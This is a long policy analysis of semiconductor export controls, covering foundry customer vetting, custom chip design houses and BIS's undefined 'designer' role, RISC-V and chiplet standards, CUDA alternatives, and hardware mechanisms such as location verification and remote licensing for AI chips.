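Spreading production across more foundries might not have helped. Suppose each foundry catches 95 per cent of disguised customers. If the foundries' checks are independent, a disguised customer that can approach ten of them has a 40 per cent chance of deceiving at least one. With a single foundry, it has a 5 per cent chance on its first attempt. It could come back under another name, but the foundry might recognise the design. TSMC had made Huawei's earlier Ascend processors, so its engineers may have been able to spot similarities if its contracts allowed them to look.

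Ten smaller foundries might each have had less capacity to sell, which would limit the damage from any one failure. That advantage would disappear if a customer could order from several of them. On balance, a single foundry seems easier to police, provided that the government checks how it vets customers instead of trusting a large, reputable company to get it right.

Nobody discovered the diversion until a private firm examined a finished Huawei processor, by which point TSMC may already have made most of the dies. BIS now receives regular reports on some designers before their chips appear in other companies' products, but it still depends on foundries to notice when a customer's ownership papers are false.

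## Custom chip design houses and who counts as the designer

A design house turns a customer's specification into a chip design. It often also orders the chips from the foundry and sells them to the customer, as Broadcom does with Google's TPUs. American rules for foundries depend heavily on who designed a chip, but they do not define "designer", and in a custom chip project the word could describe either the design house or the customer.

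### From specification to delivery

A project starts with a specification of what calculations the chip must do, how quickly, and with how much memory and power. The design house learns the intended performance from this document but depends on the customer to say who will use the chip.

Engineers then write the logic design, which is code that describes the chip's calculating units and the paths between them. Google does much of this work for its TPUs, while a customer with few chip engineers can leave it to the design house. Anyone with the complete logic design and the planned clock speed can work out the chip's TPP. For example, a chip might have 262,144 units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total, 1.5 billion times a second. BIS counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the chip performs about 786 trillion operations per second. Multiplying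 786 by the 8-bit length gives a TPP of about 6,300, which is above the main limit of 4,800.

The design house adds licensed circuit blocks for common tasks, such as moving data between the processor and its memory. A firm that licenses out one block usually can't tell how fast the whole chip will be or who will use it. Blocks for very fast connections are hard to design, so owning good ones helps a design house win customers. Qualcomm, an American company best known for phone chips, paid about $2.4 billion for the connection specialist AlphaWave Semi, according to *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026).

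Next, the design house does the physical layout, deciding where every circuit and wire goes on the die. It then sends the layout file to the foundry, a step called tape-out. BIS lets foundries use this file to count transistors when a chip is close to the limit, but the count does not show how fast the chip is. The design house still knows much more about performance than the foundry.

Whoever tests the chips after packaging learns their actual speed. In a full-service project, the design house orders the fabrication, packaging and testing and delivers the chips, so the foundry's paperwork may name only the design house. If the customer is a cloud company that rents out its chips, only the cloud company can see who uses them.

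### The main design houses

Broadcom, an American company, is the largest custom chip design house. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent about $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. The business has grown quickly since then. At $12,000 each, the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 would have cost $9.6 billion.

Marvell, also American, has worked on custom chips for Amazon and Microsoft. MediaTek of Taiwan makes most of its money from phone chips, and its largest custom chip customer is Google. MediaTek expects about $2 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Chinese site DoNews. It aims for 15 per cent of an $80 billion market in 2027, or $12 billion. Nvidia announced a $3.5 billion investment in MediaTek in September, even though MediaTek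 helps large customers build alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

Alchip and Global Unichip are smaller Taiwanese firms that specialise in design services. Alchip has worked on Amazon's AI chips, and TSMC is Global Unichip's largest shareholder. VeriSilicon and Brite Semiconductor offer similar services in China.

### Why customers don't go straight to the foundry

Many customers use a design house for ordinary commercial reasons. A company that needs one chip every few years has little reason to employ a full layout team, and a foundry would rather support a few large customers than hundreds of small ones. A design house spreads its engineers and software across many projects. It can also help a customer get manufacturing capacity. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is working with Qualcomm on a central processing unit (CPU) partly for this reason, according to *ByteDance targets early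 next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026).

Another reason some Chinese companies use design houses is that TSMC will not accept them as direct customers. Li writes in *Unveiling Sophgo* that TSMC asks new customers for detailed documents about their products and supply chains, and is especially careful with computing and radio chips. Many Chinese applicants fail these checks. Companies that can't open an account with TSMC increasingly go through Alchip or Global Unichip, while VeriSilicon and Brite help smaller Chinese customers get access to foundries.

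A company that goes through a design house after TSMC turns it away isn't necessarily doing anything illegal, since TSMC may have rejected it for small orders or incomplete paperwork. But TSMC then has to rely partly on the design house's checks. Sophgo, whose dies reached Huawei, offered its own customers help from design through to manufacturing, so even an order from an established chip company might be for someone else's product. Alchip denied any involvement with Huawei after TechInsights found the TSMC die.

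### Designer, exporter and attesting party

Suppose a cloud company specifies a chip, a design house lays it out and TSMC makes it. The exporter is the easiest of the three roles to assign. If TSMC ships the dies from Taiwan, it must either get a licence or overcome the January 2025 rule's presumption that they are restricted chips. If the design house later sends the finished chips to another country, it must check whether that shipment needs a licence, but it can rely on its own knowledge of the chip's performance because the presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies.

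Who must attest to the chip's performance depends on how TSMC overcomes the presumption. If TSMC relies on the designer, an approved or authorised designer must provide a datasheet or similar statement of the chip's TPP and performance density. If TSMC relies on the transistor count, the company that packages the chip must vouch for the count. A statement from the final user is not enough, so a cloud company's statement counts only if the company is also the designer.

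The regulations do not settle who counts as the designer. BIS added five definitions in the 2025 rule, including ones for foundries and packaging companies, but none for designers. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, refers only to "whichever entity designed" the chip.

Other parts of the rule offer some clues about who counts as the designer. BIS's list of approved designers includes cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) and companies that provide design services (Broadcom, Marvell, MediaTek and Qualcomm). But all four design-service companies also sell their own chips, so their approval does not prove that BIS counts laying out another company's chip as designing it. Foundries' quarterly reports must name both each chip's designer and the authorised designer that bought the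 chip, which suggests that these can be different companies.

BIS will not approve companies that have never designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips and have no credible plans to do so, reasoning that they can't attest to the performance of chips they haven't worked on themselves. This suggests a practical definition of the designer as a company that did enough of the work to know how the chip performs. Google would qualify as the designer of the TPU, and Broadcom might too. A company that only wrote a specification probably would not.

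That definition would give foundries reliable performance figures. It would do less to keep Chinese companies from getting chips through intermediaries, because to prevent that, BIS needs to know who commissioned the chip. A design house could report the performance accurately without mentioning that its customer is Chinese.

Alchip and Global Unichip were not among the 33 designers on BIS's original list, but as Taiwanese companies they could qualify as authorised designers. If they do, the foundry has to state on BIS's vetting form whether any other party to the transaction has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. It must also state whether invoices name other companies, whether the order is too large for a company of the designer's size, and whether money is coming from a country not involved in the transaction. Honest answers would reveal many Chinese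 customers behind a Taiwanese design house. CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, a copy of the regulations, shows that the form was still in force in August 2026.

Foundries do not have to report on approved designers, so BIS could learn more about a small order from Alchip than about a huge one from Broadcom. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes the rule as an attempt to give BIS direct visibility. For the largest design houses, though, BIS relies on its original approval. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) points out that the new checks supplement foundries' older duties. A foundry that notices warning signs in an order from Broadcom must therefore still investigate.

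### Google's TPU and Broadcom

Whether Google or Broadcom counts as the TPU's designer makes almost no difference, because BIS has approved both. A TPU v7 also has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the main limit, so no truthful datasheet could show that it is unrestricted, and TSMC has to treat it as restricted. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination and recipient.

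Google has mostly used TPUs in its own data centres, which makes the recipient easy to identify. Broadcom knows how many chips it delivers to Google and TSMC knows how many dies it makes for Broadcom, but neither can see which cloud customers rent the TPUs.

Epoch AI reports that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to companies other than Google, including Anthropic. This changes Broadcom's role, because it then has to find out where the chips are going and who will use them, much as Nvidia does. That is simple for a well-known American buyer, but it would be harder if Broadcom began selling to many smaller cloud companies abroad.

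### ByteDance's custom chips

ByteDance has several chip projects, and news reports sometimes conflate them. The company started an AI chip team in 2019 and set out to build an accelerator modelled on the TPU. The chip reached tape-out in 2026 but did not perform as well as ByteDance had hoped, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. The team is developing a successor chip, though its head has submitted his resignation.

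ByteDance has also turned to outside firms. In June 2026 Reuters reported that it was discussing custom chips with Qualcomm. One source said these were video processors, with mass production planned by the end of the year. The companies had not yet signed anything. According to DoNews, Bloomberg later reported that ByteDance had reached a deal with Qualcomm earlier in the year for millions of AI chips. It is unclear whether these are the same chips. James (2026) reported in *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* that Qualcomm was also planning AI accelerators for China that would stay within the American performance limits.

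In October, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from MediaTek. According to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026), ByteDance could become MediaTek's second-largest custom chip customer after Google, but the deal was not final and the number of chips was unknown. Manoj (2026) writes in *ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

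ByteDance's CPU is a separate project. The company has used an early version since late 2025 and wants to finish the next design by early 2027, with mass production in the second half of that year. The foundry rule's presumption does not distinguish between CPUs and AI accelerators, so a foundry using an advanced process could still need a licence to make the CPU.

Whether a foundry needs a licence for these projects can depend on who counts as the designer, which is unresolved. If it is MediaTek or Qualcomm, both of which BIS has approved, the foundry can accept the designer's datasheet as evidence that a chip is below the limits. If it is ByteDance, the foundry would need a licence, because it can't rely on the datasheet and has had no other route since the November 2026 rule.

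ByteDance's own accelerator is the clearest case, since its engineers developed the design. The MediaTek chips are harder to classify without knowing how the companies would divide the work. If ByteDance supplied the logic design and MediaTek only laid it out, MediaTek could hardly claim to be the sole designer. That claim would be much stronger if MediaTek adapted one of its own designs to ByteDance's needs. TSMC may refuse the order either way, since its staff have new guidance to look at the companies that intermediaries serve. BIS could remove the uncertainty by defining "designer" when it revises the November rule.

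ByteDance can afford to keep trying. DoNews reports that it is considering raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 figure. But even with a good design, it would still be short of other components. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year by 2030 on substrates, the small circuit boards that connect the dies in a package to the rest of the computer. Huawei's chip division and other Chinese companies are competing for the same supply.

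### A way around the controls, or another place to check?

The performance limits apply to every company's chips, so a custom chip above them needs a licence just as an H100 does. Design houses therefore do not give Chinese companies a legal way to buy chips as powerful as Nvidia's best, but they do offer a larger choice of chips below the limits. A customer can have one built for its own software, which may make up for some of the lost speed.

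A chip with a TPP of 1,500 is below even the lowest limit, but a million of them would have the same theoretical processing speed as about 95,000 H100s. Linking a million chips would be harder than linking the H100s. If Qualcomm and MediaTek can supply millions of such chips, Nvidia's decision to stop shipping to China will have less effect.

Design houses could also make illegal purchases easier, because they put another company between the foundry and the real customer. However, no public evidence shows that a design house helped Sophgo's dies reach Huawei, and other kinds of intermediaries can also hide a buyer.

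There is also a good case for using design houses to enforce the rules. They work with a customer for a year or more, know how fast the chip will be, and often know where to deliver it. Only a few can handle projects as large as Google's TPUs.

Their commercial interests make them less reliable as inspectors. In April 2021, the United States put Phytium, a Chinese designer of supercomputer processors, on the Entity List. Phytium had its chips made at TSMC through Alchip, and had provided more than a third of Alchip's revenue the previous year. A firm that depends so much on one customer has a strong reason not to scrutinise it. VeriSilicon and Brite would also face pressure at home if they reported Chinese customers to the US government. As Chinese companies, they can't become approved or authorised designers.

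A second check is most useful if it is independent of the first. Suppose that a design house and a foundry each catch 80 per cent of disguised customers. If their checks are independent, 4 per cent of disguised customers get past both. If the foundry accepts the design house's word, 20 per cent do. When the design house is an approved designer, the current rule is closer to having the foundry accept its word. BIS could make the checks more independent by requiring foundries to find out and report who commissioned each custom chip, including those from Broadcom and MediaTek.

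## Open instruction sets and chiplet standards

Companies that design their own chips can use free, published standards for part of the work. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may build processors for, and UCIe is a standard for connecting dies inside a package. Some American politicians fear that RISC-V will help China avoid export controls. Open standards make chip designs harder to control, but a designer that uses them still needs a foundry, memory and packaging.

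### What RISC-V provides

An instruction set defines the commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, and the binary code for each. A compiler translates software into these commands. A program compiled for one instruction set will not run directly on a processor built for another.

According to CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, most laptops and desktop computers use x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD, and nearly all phones use Arm. A company needs a licence from Arm to build an Arm processor. RISC-V International, the association that maintains RISC-V, charges no royalties and publishes the standard under permanently open licences.

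The association does not support hardware projects. The standard specifies which instructions a processor must execute, but a designer still has to build or buy the circuits that carry them out. The 2026 survey *RISC-V and machine learning* describes the American company SiFive as the market leader in licensing ready-made RISC-V cores, the complete processing units that go inside a chip. Jon Peddie Research's *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer* (2026) argues that what a core does and how well it fits the rest of the system matter much more than its instruction set.

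Designers may also add their own instructions, which is useful for AI but can leave different companies' chips unable to run the same software. 钛媒体's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根* reports that a standard for RISC-V servers, released in June 2026, should let one copy of the Linux operating system run on any compliant machine. According to the article, Arm and x86 are still likely to stay ahead in high-end general computing because customers would have to move so much software to RISC-V.

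### RISC-V in AI chips

In most AI chips that use RISC-V, the RISC-V cores organise the work while other circuits do the large matrix calculations. Nvidia puts 10 to 40 RISC-V cores in each of its chips to manage power, memory, security and video, according to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025). Google's data centres use a SiFive core as a host processor for AI computing. In Meta's own accelerators, each processing element has two RISC-V cores for calculations on lists of numbers and a separate engine for matrices, according to StorageReview.

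The startup Tenstorrent goes furthest in advertising its open design. According to *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026), the company's Blackhole chip has 120 cores, each with five small RISC-V processors. Two of these move data in and out, and the other three load it into the arithmetic units, send those units instructions, and store the results. The five processors do none of an AI model's arithmetic themselves. The matrix unit beside them performs 2,048 multiplications per clock cycle.

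An open instruction set does not exempt a chip from export controls. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives Blackhole's speed as 745 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 5,960, which is above the main American limit of 4,800. That figure assumes 140 cores, but with 120 the TPP would still exceed the limit, at about 5,100.

Chinese companies are building RISC-V chips too. The startup EVAS makes AI accelerators called Epoch and connects 32 to 128 of them in one system. *刚刚，业界首个RISC-V AI算力超节点方案，首秀WAIC 2026* (云鹏, 2026), an enthusiastic account of the product's launch, calls the technology entirely independent, but it doesn't name the foundry or explain how Epoch divides the work between RISC-V cores and matrix circuits.

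Alibaba's XuanTie C950 is a CPU with RISC-V cores and an added AI engine. According to TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba has verified the design on a 5-nanometre process, and sources told Nikkei that TSMC may manufacture it. Alibaba can use the instruction set without permission, but under the November 2026 rule, TSMC would need an American licence to ship Alibaba such a chip.

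### Why export law barely reaches RISC-V

American export regulations generally do not apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A licence requirement would be hard to enforce on a document that a Chinese engineer can download. The exclusion covers only what is public, so a core that SiFive supplies under a confidential contract can still fall under the regulations, as can a finished chip based on a freely available design.

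RISC-V began at the University of California, Berkeley, with some Pentagon funding, and an American foundation oversaw it at first. In 2019 the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that nobody had yet restricted its international work but that members were worried about possible trade curbs. Some had said they would be much more comfortable if the foundation were not American. The foundation reincorporated in Switzerland in March 2020.

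In October 2023 several members of Congress asked the Biden administration to restrict American work on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted Americans to get a licence before doing such work. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Lawmakers Want to Block China from 'American' RISC-V* quotes the complaint that China's Communist Party was using RISC-V to get around American dominance of the intellectual property needed for chip design. The House committee on competition with China sent the Commerce Secretary a similar letter that November. In *Understanding “RISC-y Business”*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) explained, but did not endorse, the reasoning that the United States would accept slower progress in chips for a larger lead over China.

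CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought this was likely to fail. The restricted AI chips mostly used proprietary instruction sets, so RISC-V did little to undermine the controls. RISC-V could matter later if ordinary CPUs became fast enough to exceed the limits. But BIS could not stop a Swiss association from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members. It could only restrict Americans, which might give Chinese companies more influence over RISC-V and encourage American startups to move abroad. When BIS restricted dealings with Huawei in 2019, American companies withdrew from telecommunications standards groups, and BIS had to create an exception to let them return.

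Senator Mark Warner (2025) reopened the debate in September 2025 with a letter to BIS. He wrote that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, which are on the Entity List, held nearly half the seats on RISC-V International's board. He asked BIS to consider treating some American contributions to a project as exports when listed companies help govern it, and to issue guidance for American companies that join open-source and standards groups. But none of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November 2026 rule concerns instruction sets.

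Beijing has encouraged the use of RISC-V. Warner cites a March 2025 Reuters report that the government was preparing a policy to promote it nationwide. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has since unveiled Xiangshan, a fast RISC-V processor. In July 2026, Alibaba vice-president Qi Xiaoning said companies from the United States, China, India, Brazil and Europe were still developing RISC-V together (Shen, 2026, *World working together ‘as one ecosystem’ on RISC-V chip research*). Alibaba has an interest in that cooperation, but CSET had also expected the work to continue if the United States restricted it.

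### Arm licences and design software

Chip designers can use RISC-V to avoid depending on an instruction-set supplier that a government can order to cut them off. In May 2019 Arm told its staff to stop working with Huawei because Arm's designs contained American technology. Arm resumed work with Huawei later that year, after concluding that its newer designs counted as British. Huawei already had a long-term licence and kept designing Arm processors. A government that can give Arm orders can therefore cut a customer off from future designs, but it is harder to take back what the customer already has.

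Design software is harder to replace. Engineers can't arrange tens of billions of transistors by hand, so they use programs that place and connect the circuits, check that signals arrive on time, and check the layout against the foundry's rules. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate this market along with a largely American-based division of Germany's Siemens. A RISC-V designer needs these programs as much as an Arm designer does. Open-source alternatives exist but are mostly suited to older manufacturing processes.

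In late May 2025 BIS told all three companies that they needed export licences to supply design software to China. Customers there could generally keep using installed programs until their software licences expired, but the companies stopped providing updates and support. BIS lifted the restriction in early July as part of a trade arrangement that also covered Chinese exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Six weeks was too short to show whether Chinese designers could manage without the three companies, but the episode showed that the United States could make the companies comply and was willing to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions.

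Narrower restrictions remain. Since August 2022, BIS has required licences for software that helps design the gate-all-around transistors used in the newest processes. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over earlier sales to a Chinese military university.

### How chiplets and UCIe work

A lithography machine can normally expose a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one step. The H100's die is close to this limit. Designers who want a larger processor therefore put several dies in one package. Nvidia's B200 has two large dies, and Meta's planned MTIA 500 will have four compute dies surrounded by HBM, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

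Nvidia and Meta can design both ends of each connection themselves. Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), which Intel, AMD, Arm, TSMC, Samsung and other companies launched in 2022, is meant to let chiplets from different companies work together. A connection takes several steps:

1. Each designer puts standard connection circuits along the edge of its die, with the contacts in an agreed pattern.
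2. The foundries make the dies, and someone tests them so that only working ones go into packages.
3. A packaging company places the dies side by side. It joins them through an ordinary package base or, for more bandwidth, through silicon with much finer wiring.
4. When the processor starts, the dies test the wires, replace faulty ones with spares and agree on a speed.
5. The sending die divides its data into blocks and adds a code for detecting errors. The receiving die asks for a block again if the code does not match.

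UCIe covers little beyond the connection between dies. Companies that combine their dies in one package must still agree on how to power and cool them, how software will use them and who pays if the package fails. China has its own chiplet standard, which an industry association approved in December 2022.

#### Yield

Smaller dies waste less silicon, because one defect ruins a smaller area. In a simple model, the share of dies without defects is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. The table below compares one die of 800 square millimetres with four chiplets of 220 square millimetres each, including 10 per cent extra area for connections. The calculation uses an assumed 99 per cent success rate for attaching each chiplet.

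| | One large die | Four chiplets |
|---|---|---|
| **Good factory (0.1 defects per cm²)** | | |
| Dies without defects | 45% | 80% |
| Silicon used per working processor | 1,780 mm² | 1,140 mm² |
| **Poor factory (0.5 defects per cm²)** | | |
| Dies without defects | 1.8% | 33% |
| Silicon used per working processor | 43,700 mm² | 2,750 mm² |

Chiplets save a factory with few defects about a third of its silicon, while a factory with many defects needs only a sixteenth of the silicon it would use without them. Chiplets could therefore be especially valuable to a country whose factories have high defect rates.

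In practice, chiplets have a smaller advantage over a large die, because designers can build spare circuits into the large die and switch off faulty ones. ServeTheHome reports that each compute die in Meta's MTIA 400 has an extra row of processing elements for this purpose. A failed assembly can also waste several good dies and the expensive HBM beside them.

#### Bandwidth and power

Four dies, each with a quarter of the H100's processing speed, match its total speed on paper but lose time when they wait for data from one another. Two dies, each with half the H100's speed, would need about 1.1 milliseconds of calculation to multiply two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers. If each die starts with half of each matrix, it must also fetch about 67 megabytes from the other die.

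A UCIe module for advanced packaging has 64 data lanes in each direction. At 32 billion bits per second per lane, it can carry 256 gigabytes per second each way, so the exchange takes 0.26 milliseconds. That adds 24 per cent to the total time if the dies can't calculate while they wait. Twenty modules would cut the added time to about 1 per cent. Over an ordinary server connection of 64 gigabytes per second, the exchange would take almost as long as the calculation.

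Twenty UCIe modules carry about 10 terabytes per second in both directions combined, the figure Nvidia quotes for the connection inside the B200. With advanced packaging, they need less than 8 millimetres of the die's edge. With an ordinary package base, the same bandwidth would need about 45 millimetres under the original standard, more than the longest side of the largest possible die. A 2025 version of the standard doubles the top speed, but the best connections still depend on advanced packaging.

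UCIe's target for advanced packaging is about 0.25 picojoules per bit, so moving 10 terabytes per second would take around 20 watts, a small share of the power used by a 1,000-watt processor. At 5 picojoules per bit, a connection across a circuit board would take 400 watts for the same traffic.

An older manufacturing process adds more to a chip's power use than the connections between chiplets do. TSMC said that its 5-nanometre process used about 30 per cent less power than its 7-nanometre process at the same speed. At that ratio, a copy of the 700-watt H100 made from 7-nanometre chiplets would use about 1,000 watts. It would also need up to 1.8 times as much silicon, because the older process fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre.

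### CUDA and its alternatives

An open instruction set does little to free customers from Nvidia's CUDA software. Nvidia announced CUDA support for RISC-V in July 2025, but RISC-V International's *Nvidia’s CUDA platform now supports RISC-V* (2025) explains that this applies to the CPU. The GPU doing the calculations still has to come from Nvidia.

AMD's ROCm is a largely open-source alternative to Nvidia's CUDA. ServerNews' *SiFive и AMD займутся оптимизацией ROCm для RISC-V* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a RISC-V server used ROCm to run a small AI model on AMD graphics cards. Many developers use PyTorch or JAX, free programming frameworks that can translate the same model for different chips, instead of writing directly for either system. According to Converge Digest, Meta's version of these tools lets models run on both GPUs and its own accelerators without being rewritten.

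Making software work on a new chip can take a lot of effort. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* identified immature software as Tenstorrent's main constraint in early 2026. By November, Moritz and Dong had made its chips appear to PyTorch and JAX as Google TPUs. Their software passes most of the relevant test suites and can train models and serve them to users. They made nearly 400 patches to Tenstorrent's software, changing more than 50,000 lines of code, and wrote about 15,000 new lines. Developers still have to replace any routines they hand-tuned for the TPU.

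This burden is serious for a startup but manageable for Alibaba or Huawei. It may also be shrinking, as EVAS reports that AI agents have cut the time to write and tune low-level routines for its chips from weeks to days.

A Chinese company that owns older Nvidia chips, or rents newer ones abroad, has a good reason to keep using CUDA. One that can't get any Nvidia chips has to move its code to another platform, however difficult that is. The move may delay its projects by months, but each program it moves makes it less dependent on Nvidia. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the argument, made by Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others, that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Keeping China dependent would require the United States to keep supplying chips good enough that Chinese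 companies don't switch, so the strategy can't be combined with a complete ban for long.

### Whether open standards weaken the chokepoints

The argument that concentrated supply makes AI governable begins with the small number of firms involved. RISC-V and UCIe could increase the number of chip designers by lowering design costs, though the savings are modest for a leading AI chip, whose matrix circuits usually have a proprietary instruction set. Neither standard adds foundries or HBM suppliers.

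Governments lose some legal authority over chip designs that use open standards. The US government could press Arm to refuse a customer, but it can't withdraw a standard that is already public. It keeps its authority over TSMC, because the foreign direct product rule depends on the tools used to make a chip. The foundry rules don't depend on the instruction set either.

Suppliers may find it harder to know what processor their dies will go into. If one processor combined dies from three foundries, each foundry would know about only its own. BIS's practice of counting transistors across the whole package helps, but it relies on the packaging company to see and report all the dies.

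Open standards matter most for whether restricted buyers can find substitutes. These buyers can replace Arm with RISC-V and, with more work, CUDA with other software. Design software is harder to replace, and HBM is harder still. Tenstorrent avoids HBM by using ordinary graphics memory, but its Blackhole chip has a memory bandwidth of about 512 gigabytes per second, less than a sixth of the H100's. Open standards also don't reduce the number of chips that advanced AI needs.

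The best argument for worrying about open standards is that the United States may want to fall back on controlling chip designs if China's factories improve enough, and RISC-V will have removed one way to do so. Chiplets could make this happen sooner by making poor factories more productive. Warner's concern about American companies helping to build RISC-V is reasonable even if it has changed little so far.

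The argument against restricting open instruction sets and chiplet standards is that manufacturing affects China's computing power far more. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States enforced its export controls strictly, it would have 17 times as much computing power in 2030 as Chinese companies could use if China's chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew quickly. Keeping American engineers out of RISC-V meetings would do little to change that production, and it would reduce American influence over a standard that Nvidia, Google and Meta already use. Advanced packaging deserves more attention from export control officials, because without it Chinese designers would struggle to combine many small dies into a processor that works like one large chip.

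## Hardware-enabled mechanisms and the number of chip designers

Export licences and foundry checks work mostly before a chip is delivered. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its built-in software (firmware) that helps a government or seller check or limit who uses the chip, where, and for what after it is sold. The chip's designer usually has to add the mechanism, so these mechanisms should be easier to introduce when there are few designers. But most are years from ready, and location verification, the one that is nearly ready, can't show who is using a chip.

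In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, ranging from inspections to off-switches. "Currently deployable" methods already exist, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no new research. Others require research and development (R&D), and the least mature are speculative. The ratings for the four main kinds of hardware-enabled mechanism are:

| Mechanism | What someone must build | Who would build it | Rating |
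|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Firmware that answers timing signals, and a network of servers to send them | Chip designers, with a government or contractor running the servers | Near-term in software; R&D for versions that resist tampering |
| Usage reporting | Counters that the owner can't alter | Chip designers | R&D |
| Remote licensing | Circuits that slow or stop a chip without a valid licence, and an office to issue licences | Chip designers and one or more governments | R&D, but politically speculative |
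| Workload verification | A protected area that works across thousands of chips, and methods for checking training runs | Chip designers, cloud companies and researchers | R&D |

### Location verification by signal delay

To locate a chip, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it at the factory and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time taken limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways:

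Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 km from the server. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A cautious inspector could assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

How useful this is depends on where the server is. The nearest part of mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be on the Chinese mainland. The same response time to a server in Seoul would rule out much less, because Beijing is only about 950 km away. Parts of China are about 350 km from Seoul, so only a response within about 3.5 milliseconds would rule out the whole country. Using several servers narrows the area where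 the chip could be, since it must be within range of all of them.

A slow response is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay. A chip that doesn't respond might be in a smuggler's data centre, or its owner might have switched it off or disconnected it from the internet for security. Officials would need a rule for chips that don't respond before they could enforce anything.

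CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart, and sometimes to identify the country. For example, Johor Bahru, a Malaysian city with many data centres, is less than 20 miles from Singapore. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, though Ansari considers the method harder to fool than satellite positioning.

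Location verification is attractive mainly because it is cheap. The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the answers. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, and that setting up and running the system would cost less than $1 million over several years, about the price of 50 H100s.

### Usage reporting, licensing and workload verification

An H100 already has counters that record its operations, data transfers and power draw. Engineers use these counters to find faults, but the counters were not designed to stop a chip's owner from altering the readings. Ansari thinks they could support domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow, but not an agreement between rival states.

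One stronger design would spread small security blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would add at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. That is a small addition. It is much harder to make a counter that inspectors can trust after the owner has had the chip in a private laboratory for a year, and no working prototype exists.

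Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms. Chips containing them would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, the chips would therefore be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Remote licensing would let an authority stop a chip as well as observe it. Each signed licence would allow a set amount of use, after which the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new licence. In one proposed version, an unlicensed GPU would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. At that speed, an H100 would have a TPP of about 158, a tenth of the lowest threshold in the American limits. Part of the idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

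Licensing could make smuggled chips nearly useless, which a location check can't do. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down an ally's data centres during a trade dispute. Ansari expects many states to find this power unacceptable. Governments could share it by requiring several of them to agree before a chip is disabled, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

Workload verification would let a developer prove facts about a training run, such as that it stayed below a legal limit, without revealing the model. The H100's protected area, which even the machine's owner can't inspect, is a starting point, but as of April 2025 it did not support jobs running on several GPUs at once, and training leading models takes thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of GPUs would support such jobs.

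Another method is for developers to save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of training to check that one saved copy leads to the next. They would need a computing cluster that both sides trust, and researchers have not yet developed one that is both secure and efficient.

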